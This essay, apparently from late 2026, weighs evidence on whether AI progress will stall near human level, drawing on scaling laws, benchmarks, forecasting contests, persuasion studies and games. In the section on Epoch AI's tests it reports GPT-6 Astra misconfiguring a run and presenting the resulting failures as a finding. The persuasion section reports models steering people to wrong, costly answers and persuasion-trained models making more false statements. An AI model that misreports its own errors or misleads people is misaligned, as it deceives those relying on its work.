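The most advanced models of late 2026 are still stronger in some areas than in others. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. Epoch AI calculates the index from 41 benchmarks, giving more credit for success on harder ones. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on maths benchmarks alone, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167.

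The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a similar profile. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. Astra came first overall but was poor at software engineering. These differences between fields could reflect a trade-off inside the models, but the developers' priorities explain them at least as well.

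Epoch AI's tests of AI models on its own work show a larger gap. In October 2026, the leading models' work on jobs such as designing graphics and planning research met, on average, 65% of the standards that Hong and colleagues apply to employees. A person would still have to find and fix the failures. The models did better at well-defined jobs, such as programming and data analysis, than at those that required judgement.

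In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples to follow. A general system that relies on specialist tools has to notice when a result comes from a badly chosen setting, and GPT-6 Astra didn't do so in the pilot.

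In November 2026, Hong repeated the test with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch AI's own work and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Some of this difference may be due to chance or the graders' tastes, since the test covers a limited number of jobs at one organisation. Even so, models with similar general scores can differ a lot in their usefulness for a particular job.

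Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre, though even they fell short of the standard for employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people. These weaknesses don't seem to result from being good at maths or programming, since better judgement about research would help with both. Hong and colleagues had already dropped one simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work.

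## Scaling laws and diminishing returns to learning

For years, developers have made models better at most things by training larger ones on more data, but each tenfold increase in resources lowers prediction error by less than the one before. If the gains keep shrinking, AI might stall near human level because further improvement would be too expensive.

### Loss, model size and data

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. If it gave the correct token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. That is 0 for a certain and correct prediction, and about 2.3 for a probability of one in ten. A scaling law relates the average loss *L* to the model's *N* parameters and the *D* tokens it learned from:

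*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

The last two terms shrink as the model and its data grow, and their sum is the reducible loss. *E* is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and its data become.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to results from more than 400 models, and trained a model called Chinchilla according to their findings. The fit became a standard reference, but it was wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had also rounded one exponent enough to distort its predictions. The corrected formula is

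*L* = 1.82 + 482 / *N*^0.348 + 2,085 / *D*^0.366

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters (*N*) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (*D*). The first row of the table shows the corrected formula's result for these values, and each of the next two rows increases both values tenfold. Training computation is proportional to *N* × *D*, so each row requires a hundred times as much computation as the one above.

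| Parameters | Tokens | Computation (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10²⁷ | 0.030 | 1.848 |

Both steps cut the reducible loss by 56%, but the first removes 0.088 and the second only 0.039. At this rate, halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the computation. The latency limit on training runs, described earlier, is about ten thousand times the estimated size of the largest run of late 2026, which leaves room for a little over two more halvings unless methods improve. Text could run short sooner, since training at the scale in the last row takes 140 trillion tokens and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the public stock of human text was around 300 trillion.

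These are extrapolations, and fits that match the existing results equally well can give very different predictions for larger models. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) refitted four published sets of results with the standard method, then looked for other fits that were at least as good. Far beyond the largest models in the data, the fits' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of this spread arose because the standard method often misses the best fit, but in artificial data, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic errors in another of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods.

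Nobody knows precisely how far today's models are from the irreducible loss. The 2024 correction alone raised the estimate of that loss from 1.69 to 1.82 and lowered the estimate of Chinchilla's reducible loss from 0.23 to 0.16.

### What the irreducible loss limits

Suppose a text reports a series of fair coin tosses. Even a mind that understood everything in the text could do no better than give heads and tails a probability of one half each, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on every toss. Human writing is full of smaller surprises of this kind, such as which name an author picks for a character or which of two synonyms comes next.

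The irreducible loss depends on the text being predicted. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) gives a fitted value of about 1.86 for Wikipedia and 1.37 for Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories written by an AI model. The lower value for Cosmopedia doesn't imply that a system could become more intelligent by training on it than on Wikipedia. The fitted values may also include errors that the type of model used can't eliminate, in which case a better design could achieve a lower loss.

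Language models passed people at predicting the next token years ago, while they were still much worse at most work that people care about. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people guess the next token and found that the people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3. Human performance is therefore not a level near which one would expect improvement in the loss to slow.

A small fall in average loss can also reflect a large gain in ability. If one token in a 1,000-token text gives the answer to a hard problem, a model that raises its probability for that token from 1% to 90% goes from failing the problem to nearly always solving it. Its loss on the token falls by ln 90, or 4.5, but its average loss falls by only 0.0045. Models make most of the easy gains, such as grammar and common phrases, early in training. The last few hundredths of the fall in loss may include much of the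 reasoning, although the formula can't be used to predict which abilities a given fall in loss will bring.

### Small errors over long tasks

Long tasks magnify small improvements. Suppose a task takes *n* steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the result. The agent completes the whole task with probability *p*^*n*, so it succeeds half the time on tasks of

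*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

steps. At 99% reliability per step, that is 69 steps. At 99.9% it is 693, and at 99.99% it is 6,931. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a test of single steps, but makes the tasks the agent can finish ten times as long.

When the error rate per step is small, the number of steps a system has a 50% chance of completing without an error is about 0.69 divided by that rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can manage. If the error rate falls by a constant percentage each year, that length grows exponentially. The yearly gains would look smaller and smaller on tests of single steps, even as they grew for someone assigning whole projects.

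Agents can also notice and fix their mistakes. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but fixes 90% of its errors does as well as one that errs on 0.1% of steps and fixes none. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, attributes recent progress mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with improvements in reasoning and tool use.

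But the simple model is incomplete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips were the only problem, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them. Some failures must come from skills that GPT-5 lacks, which working more carefully doesn't supply. The error rate may also have a minimum. An agent that makes an undetectable mistake on one step in a thousand has at most a 50% chance of completing a 693-step task, however well it does everything else.

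### Chollet's optimality bound

The AI researcher François Chollet has argued that learning itself has a limit. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In a later social media post, quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, which at some point brings only marginal improvement. In his view, people who imagine an AI with an IQ of 10,000 mistakenly think of a tower that can always be made taller. Towell takes him to mean that human intelligence is already close to the bound.

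Efficiency has a bound in at least some kinds of learning. Suppose a learner has to estimate how often a roughly fair coin lands heads. With *n* tosses, the best ordinary method has a typical error of about 0.5 / √*n*, which is 5 percentage points for 100 tosses. A learner that wastes a fifth of the information has an error of 5.6 points, so perfecting it would reduce the error by only about 0.6 points, much as Chollet's nearly round ball can be made only slightly rounder.

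But a machine that wastes 90% of the information and sees 10,000 tosses has an error of 1.6 points, less than a third of the perfect learner's error with 100 tosses. A bound on the conversion ratio limits what a learner can get out of given data, but not how much data it has, how long it can think, or how much it can consider at once.

Chollet anticipates part of this reply. In Towell's account, he regards the machines' advantages in speed, memory and recall as "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools". Towell answers that a tool such as a notebook stores facts but doesn't let a person think about more of them at once. Someone with 500 variables written down still has to relate them a few at a time. At one second each, checking all 124,750 pairs would take about 35 hours without a break, and checking every group of three would take 240 days. Towell's example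 is protein folding, where thousands of parts of a molecule affect one another. Scientists worked on it for decades with computers and all the methods of modern biology, but accurate predictions became routine only with AlphaFold.

Chollet could fairly answer that people built AlphaFold, so it is one more external tool. But if AI systems count as tools, the claim that people with tools can keep up puts no limit on AI. Towell's other main argument is weaker. He uses the no-free-lunch theorem to conclude that people are near the optimum only for problems like those their ancestors faced, but the theorem can't show which real problems people are bad at.

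Nobody knows how close people are to the bound. The usual candidate for a perfect learner is universal induction, which no computer can run, so nobody has measured people against it. People clearly need much less language than AI models do. By Griffiths's comparison, mentioned earlier, GPT-3 learned from at least 250 times as much language as a 20-year-old could have heard even if somebody had talked day and night. The comparison overstates the difference, since people start with inductive biases from evolution and also learn from what they see and do.

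Chollet designed a test of efficient learning called ARC, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the first version in December 2024, so Towell's claim that people score about 85% and AI systems significantly less was already out of date for that version. However, o3 used an enormous amount of computation per puzzle and had vastly more training than any person before it saw the first puzzle. Models can now learn some new rules from a few examples, but they acquire this ability very inefficiently.

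That inefficiency is a reason to expect more progress. If people are close to the bound, models have room to become hundreds of times more efficient. A model that learned as efficiently as a person and kept its far larger supply of data would be well ahead of any individual, even if no learner could be more efficient than people.

### Does human text cap a model at human level?

Predicting human writing may require abilities that the writers lack, because prediction can be harder than writing, as Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023. For example, a person can multiply two large prime numbers, write down the product, and then list the two primes. To predict that list from the product, a model has to factor the product, which is much harder than multiplying the primes. Training doesn't teach models to factor huge numbers, but it keeps rewarding better prediction after a model has become as capable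 as the writers.

Models can also do better than their sources by averaging out individual mistakes. If five experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. A model that learns from all five and gives the most common answer will beat each of them. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games between players rated up to 1,000. When it played only the moves it assigned the highest probability, its rating was about 1,500. The same method brought no such gain for a model trained on games between players rated up to 1,500, which were less varied.

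Averaging does not correct mistakes that everyone makes, and no text contains a discovery that nobody has made yet. A model that only imitates could still combine knowledge from more fields than anyone can study, which may be enough for some discoveries. But its training text becomes less useful as the model moves further beyond the best human work.

### Trial and error

Reinforcement learning doesn't need human examples. The model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself, and within days it was better than any human player. Reaching human level didn't slow it down, because its score depended only on who won.

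*Limits to Learning*, an essay on LessWrong, cautions against generalizing from Go to everything else. Go has fixed rules, so a computer can generate as many games as it likes. The outside world can't be simulated this way, so anyone who attempts something new has to fail repeatedly and learn from the failures. The essay illustrates this with a choice between an IQ of 200 and immediate access to the next fifty years of research papers, and concludes that data limit intelligence, whatever the mind is made of.

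The essay is right that better thinking can't fully replace observation, and this will slow AI down in fields that depend on long experiments. But that doesn't mean the limit is near human level. A person learns from one lifetime of experience, plus whatever they can read. A million copies of a model can each try something different, and the developer can train the next version on all the results.

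Many valuable tasks lie between Go and the outside world. For example, a computer can check a mathematical proof or run a program to see whether it works. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this is why reinforcement learning has driven progress in mathematics and programming. It is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

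Feedback of this kind also carries little information. A model that learns only whether it passed a task gets at most one bit per attempt on average, and only when its chance of passing was 50%. If the chance was one in a thousand, the average is about 0.011 bits, because the model nearly always fails as expected. At one in ten it is 0.47 bits, about forty times as much. Imitation is therefore useful preparation even for a model that will later surpass people, because it raises the chance of success enough that trial and error can work. Longer tasks also reduce how much the model learns per unit of computation, to a tenth if an attempt takes ten times as much computation and still ends in a single pass or fail.

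Some evidence of disappointing returns to reinforcement learning appeared in August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought that greatly expanding reinforcement learning might by then produce models that complete eight-hour programming tasks half the time. At that success rate, GPT-5 managed tasks of a little over two hours. Developers had greatly increased reinforcement learning, but progress was only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps.

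Letting a model reason for longer also brings diminishing returns. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its new reasoning model, o1, solved 74% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students when given one attempt at each. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and using another model to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. Using about a thousand times the computation therefore reduced failures by nearly three quarters.

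A reliable checker makes extra attempts more valuable. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 will succeed 63% of the time, and at least one of 1,000 almost always. That many attempts would use a lot of computation on one problem, but this may be worthwhile for a proof that mathematicians have sought for decades. Extra attempts don't help with a problem that the model would never solve, or one where nobody can recognise the right answer.

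### Progress on the capability index

If AI were running into a limit near human ability, general measures of progress should have begun to flatten. One such measure is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which has a linear scale with no maximum. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 in its newsletter of 11 November 2026. That is a gain of 24 points over GPT-5 in 15 months, or about 19 a year. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by an average of about 14 points a year since September 2024, so progress has, if anything, sped up. Differences of a point or two mean little, because Epoch AI recalculates all the scores as new results arrive. For example, Lee gave Fable 5.1 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave it 166 in *The Epoch Brief*.

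This index can rise steadily even if returns are diminishing steeply. At the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimated, a rise of 14 points has taken ten times as much effective compute, and another 14 would take ten times as much again. But task length has grown much faster than the index. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points roughly matched a doubling in the length of task that models could complete. A 14-point rise would then make tasks about seven times as long, so task length has grown almost in proportion to effective compute. Whether returns diminish therefore depends on whether a customer cares about index points or task length.

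### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for eight hours.

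From 2019 to early 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. By ryan_greenblatt's estimate, the doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. In METR's later data, it was about four months. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The record was then about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours.

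The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks are unreliable. When METR (2026) revised the set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. An error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but none of the variations in the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more capable people, which might distort the trend.

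Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models. Almost all tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the earlier growth in the length of tasks models could complete thus required little improvement in ability, and that growth has since kept the same pace even though longer tasks are now harder.

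METR sees no evidence of a slowdown, but explains that this can't rule out a ceiling. Growth towards a ceiling often follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential early on. Small differences in the data then lead to very different estimates of where the curve will level off.

In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that called for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits Hong's results on Epoch AI's own work.

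Evidence from inside one developer points the same way as the public trend. METR studied Anthropic in October 2026 and concluded, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This was probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on.

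Models have gone far past people at Go but lag at judging research ideas, where even experts disagree about what counts as success. This suggests that human ability is not itself the obstacle, since models should then slow down as they approach it in every field. Models can improve quickly when the result is clear, as it is in games. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of their runs at its basic difficulty.

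## Tasks that leave little room to exceed humans

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, describes two ways a task can leave little room to exceed humans. It can be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly. In tic-tac-toe, for example, either player can force a draw, so no amount of intelligence will beat a careful ten-year-old. A task can also be so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly, and an extreme example is calling a fair coin toss, which everyone gets right half the time.

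Some tasks limit how well any mind can perform, whatever its hardware. Such a limit keeps AI near human level only where people already perform close to the limit, so we need to know how close they are on each task.

### How errors grow in a chaotic system

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a temperature forecast doubles every *d* days. After *t* days

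error = starting error × 2^(*t*/*d*)

and the forecast stays useful for

*d* × log₂(largest useful error / starting error) days

If a weather forecast starts with an error of 0.1 degrees that doubles every 2 days, and becomes useless when the error reaches 3.2 degrees, it lasts five doublings, or 10 days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely allows about ten more doublings, which extends the forecast to 30 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days. A forecast for a year ahead would need measurements more than 10⁵³ times as precise as the original ones, and quantum uncertainty rules that out.

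The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than this. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as single clouds, double much faster than errors in large ones. If he is right, each gain in precision extends the forecast by less than the one before, and detailed forecasts can never reach past a few weeks.

In 2023, Heninger and Johnson put the practical limit of weather forecasting at about 10 days, after which simulations did worse than a guess based on past weather. Google DeepMind's AI model GenCast, which Ilan Price and colleagues described in 2024, makes forecasts for up to 15 days and beat the leading conventional system on 97% of the measures they tested. So there was some room for improvement, but GenCast's forecasts still fall within the few weeks that Lorenz thought possible.

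A chaotic system can still have predictable features, such as averages. London's average July rainfall is easy to estimate, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a given day next July. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find patterns of this kind that people have missed. They add that in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably.

### Are people near the limits of prediction?

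The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that limits on prediction limit how intelligent anything can be, because good decisions depend on knowing what will happen. Sotala (2017), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepted that these limits exist but replied that their existence doesn't show that humans are near them.

Sotala's main evidence is the Good Judgment Project, a contest to forecast political and economic events. The best participants, called superforecasters, beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away. Most people are therefore well below the limit of forecasting accuracy, although superforecasters could be close to it.

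Sotala gives reasons to think AI could forecast better than humans. People who imagine how a situation will develop usually keep track of only about three causes and six steps, probably because working memory is small, while computer models can handle thousands of variables. Forecasters also did better in teams, even though each member had to read much of the same material. An AI could investigate many parts of a question at once and share everything it found.

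How predictable something is also depends on who is predicting it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until people learned from modern meteorology what to measure. But some events may be impossible for any forecaster to predict. Sotala quotes a thought experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who asked how the twentieth century would have gone if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female. Their sex depended on which sperm fertilised each egg, and nobody could have predicted that from the state of the world in 1850.

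### Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about forecasting

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people are already near the ceiling at some important tasks. They predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that much of the error in these tasks comes from chance and cannot be eliminated, like the irreducible loss of a language model.

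The usual measure of forecasting accuracy, the Brier score, shows what they mean. In its simplest form it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, then

expected score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

and lower is better. For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 and someone who says 60% averages 0.22. Nearly all of the second forecaster's error is unavoidable, so even a perfect rival would look only slightly better.

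A small difference in score can still be worth a lot of money. If a contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 when the event happens, someone who knows the true chance is 70% can expect a 17% profit. The unavoidable error also isn't fixed, because the "true chance" depends on what a forecaster can find out. Someone who has read the right document might be justified in saying 95%, which would bring the unavoidable error below 0.05.

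### AI against the best human forecasters

AI has recently matched, or nearly matched, the best human forecasters, known as superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In preliminary results, seventeen entries ranked above superforecasters on questions about data such as share prices, a type of question that suits machines better.

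The human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable. *Not So Fast* also notes that one earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts.

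Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how well a forecaster would do on ForecastBench's market questions by simply copying the price.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Always saying 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
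| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The ordinary models did hardly better than a coin toss when they weren't given the price, and when they were, they did worse than if they had copied it. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was clearly better after Dominus corrected for the number of entries. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest to clearly beating the price. Other people had singled out both before the analysis, so their lead over the price is less likely to be luck than if Dominus had picked them from the results.

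Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares AI systems with current human forecasts on new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The AI team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026, and by 0.26 that summer, a difference that could easily be chance. But four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

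In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) thinks AI has already gone further. One founder told him that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. A consistent profit of that size would refute Narayanan and Kapoor, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it.

These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because no AI has clearly beaten the best people in a direct comparison, but the results would look much the same if AI were about to overtake them. If people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, AI should stay roughly level with the professionals. If not, it should pull ahead within a few seasons. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) expects further improvement, partly because AI systems still make errors that look fixable, such as failing to open web pages that people can read.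 De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best forecasters.

Even when AI is only as accurate as humans, it is much faster. De Neufville says AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. A government could therefore ask AI for forecasts of hundreds of possible policies, which would take a human team years.

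### Persuasion

AI has beaten ordinary people at persuasion in several experiments. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the debates where their persuasiveness differed. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid people to steer quiz-takers towards particular answers, and compared them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz-takers followed the model's suggestions about 8 percentage points more often than the human persuaders' suggestions. They followed the model more often even when the suggested answer was wrong and following it reduced their earnings.

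The quiz tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction more closely, because people who believed the wrong answers acted against their own interests. But they lost only small sums and had no strong prior opinions, and the human persuaders were online workers, not trained negotiators or fraudsters. The experiments show that AI is more persuasive than typical people, but not whether it is more persuasive than the best human persuaders.

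Developers can still make models more persuasive. In a study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that training a model for persuasion raised its effect on political opinions by up to 51%. The more persuasive models also made more false statements.

Chaos may limit how precisely anyone can control another person. Heninger and Johnson point out that single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, and think it likely that some human behaviour is unpredictable as a result. That would make it hard to plan a long manipulation of one individual. Unpredictability matters less to someone who wants to change many votes or sell many products, because the message only has to work on average, and a model can hold millions of conversations at once.

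### The minimum work in multiplying matrices

Mathematics can set an exact limit on a task. The school method for multiplying two matrices, or square tables of numbers, with *n* rows each takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about *n*^2.81. Researchers spent the next five decades lowering the exponent, and had reached 2.371339 before AI took over this work, according to *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026).

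In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable for matrix multiplication. Other researchers soon proved it in other ways, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit method. In November OpenAI proved that no method can achieve a lower exponent. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that the proof works by contradiction. If a faster method existed, one could repeatedly shrink a certain kind of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different, until it was smaller than another theorem allows.

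The limit holds for any intelligence. For tables with 10,000 rows, the school method takes a trillion multiplications, and by OpenAI's result every method needs at least

10,000^(9/4) / 2 = 500 million

multiplications or divisions. Many researchers had expected the true exponent to be 2, so there was less room for improvement than they hoped.

Human methods had covered 84% of the distance from 3 to 2.25. Ignoring constant factors, the remaining gap means that the best human method for tables with a million rows takes

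1,000,000^(2.371 − 2.25) ≈ 5

times as many operations as the best possible one. People were therefore fairly close to the limit on this problem, and AI has now reached it. Neither advance matters much in practice, because these methods save time only on enormous tables. A company that wants faster multiplication can still buy better chips, and the theorem doesn't restrict those.

### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn?

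In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues apply a hardness argument to intelligence itself. They imagine an engineer with unlimited access to examples of how people behave in different situations. The engineer wants to turn these examples into a program of reasonable size that behaves like a human at least slightly more often than chance. They prove that no method can do this efficiently unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The time needed would grow so fast with the size of the problem that learning would become impossible in practice. If it doubled with each extra bit in the description of a situation, for example, 300 bits would take about 10⁹⁰ steps.

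The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no method works efficiently for every possible set of examples, including sets whose pattern is as hard to find as the message in a code. Human behaviour is only one source of examples, and its patterns may be much easier to learn. Guerzhoy adds that a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" exactly and account for the inductive biases of actual learning systems.

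A problem can be intractable in general and still be solvable in the cases people care about. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a standard hard problem, yet by 2006 researchers had found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points. Language models already predict human writing far better than chance, so at least that part of human behaviour is learnable. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that writing is only a small part of what people do, but they would need to prove that the rest is hard.

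In any case, the theorem would be a strange basis for claiming that AI can only slightly exceed humans. It concerns whether a machine can learn to imitate humans at all, and doesn't limit a machine that becomes better than them at science or engineering without imitating them.

### Chess and Go

Chess players have a fairly good idea of what perfect play would achieve. In 2020 Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind had the program AlphaZero play against itself. When it had one second per move, 88% of the games were draws, and when it had one minute, 98% were. This suggests that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and that the best programs now make few serious ones.

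Ratings show how far people are from that standard. Magnus Carlsen's record rating is 2882, and the best programs have ratings of roughly 3,600 on lists of games between computers. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but if we take the gap to be 700 points, the rating formula gives the human an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(700/400)) ≈ 0.017

or about one draw in 29 games and no wins. Now suppose a perfect player won a fifth of its games against the best program and drew the rest. Its rating would be only about 70 points higher than the program's. Chess therefore has a ceiling, and machines seem to be close to it, but the best person in history was about ten times as far away.

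Go leaves more room to exceed humans. Around the start of 2017, a version of AlphaGo won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Later that year, AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against that version, so even a program that never lost to people was far from perfect.

Professional Go players had not reached the game's limit, even after a long period without improvement. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a modern program to judge 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves changed little for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo gave players something new to learn from.

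Even superhuman Go programs are still some way from perfect play. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit mistakes by KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by surrounding groups of stones that KataGo wrongly treated as safe. Playing without computer help, an amateur who learned the tactic won 14 of 15 games against a strong program.

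### Open problems in mathematics

Perfect play sets an upper limit on skill at chess, but mathematics has no comparable limit, because each proof can be used to prove more. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That rate is sixteen times the earlier record of four in a year, and more were resolved in those six months than from 1992 to 2025.

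If people had been near the limit of what is provable, AI could not have done this. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. This suggests that AI did not succeed mainly by searching for counterexamples, where speed helps more than insight.

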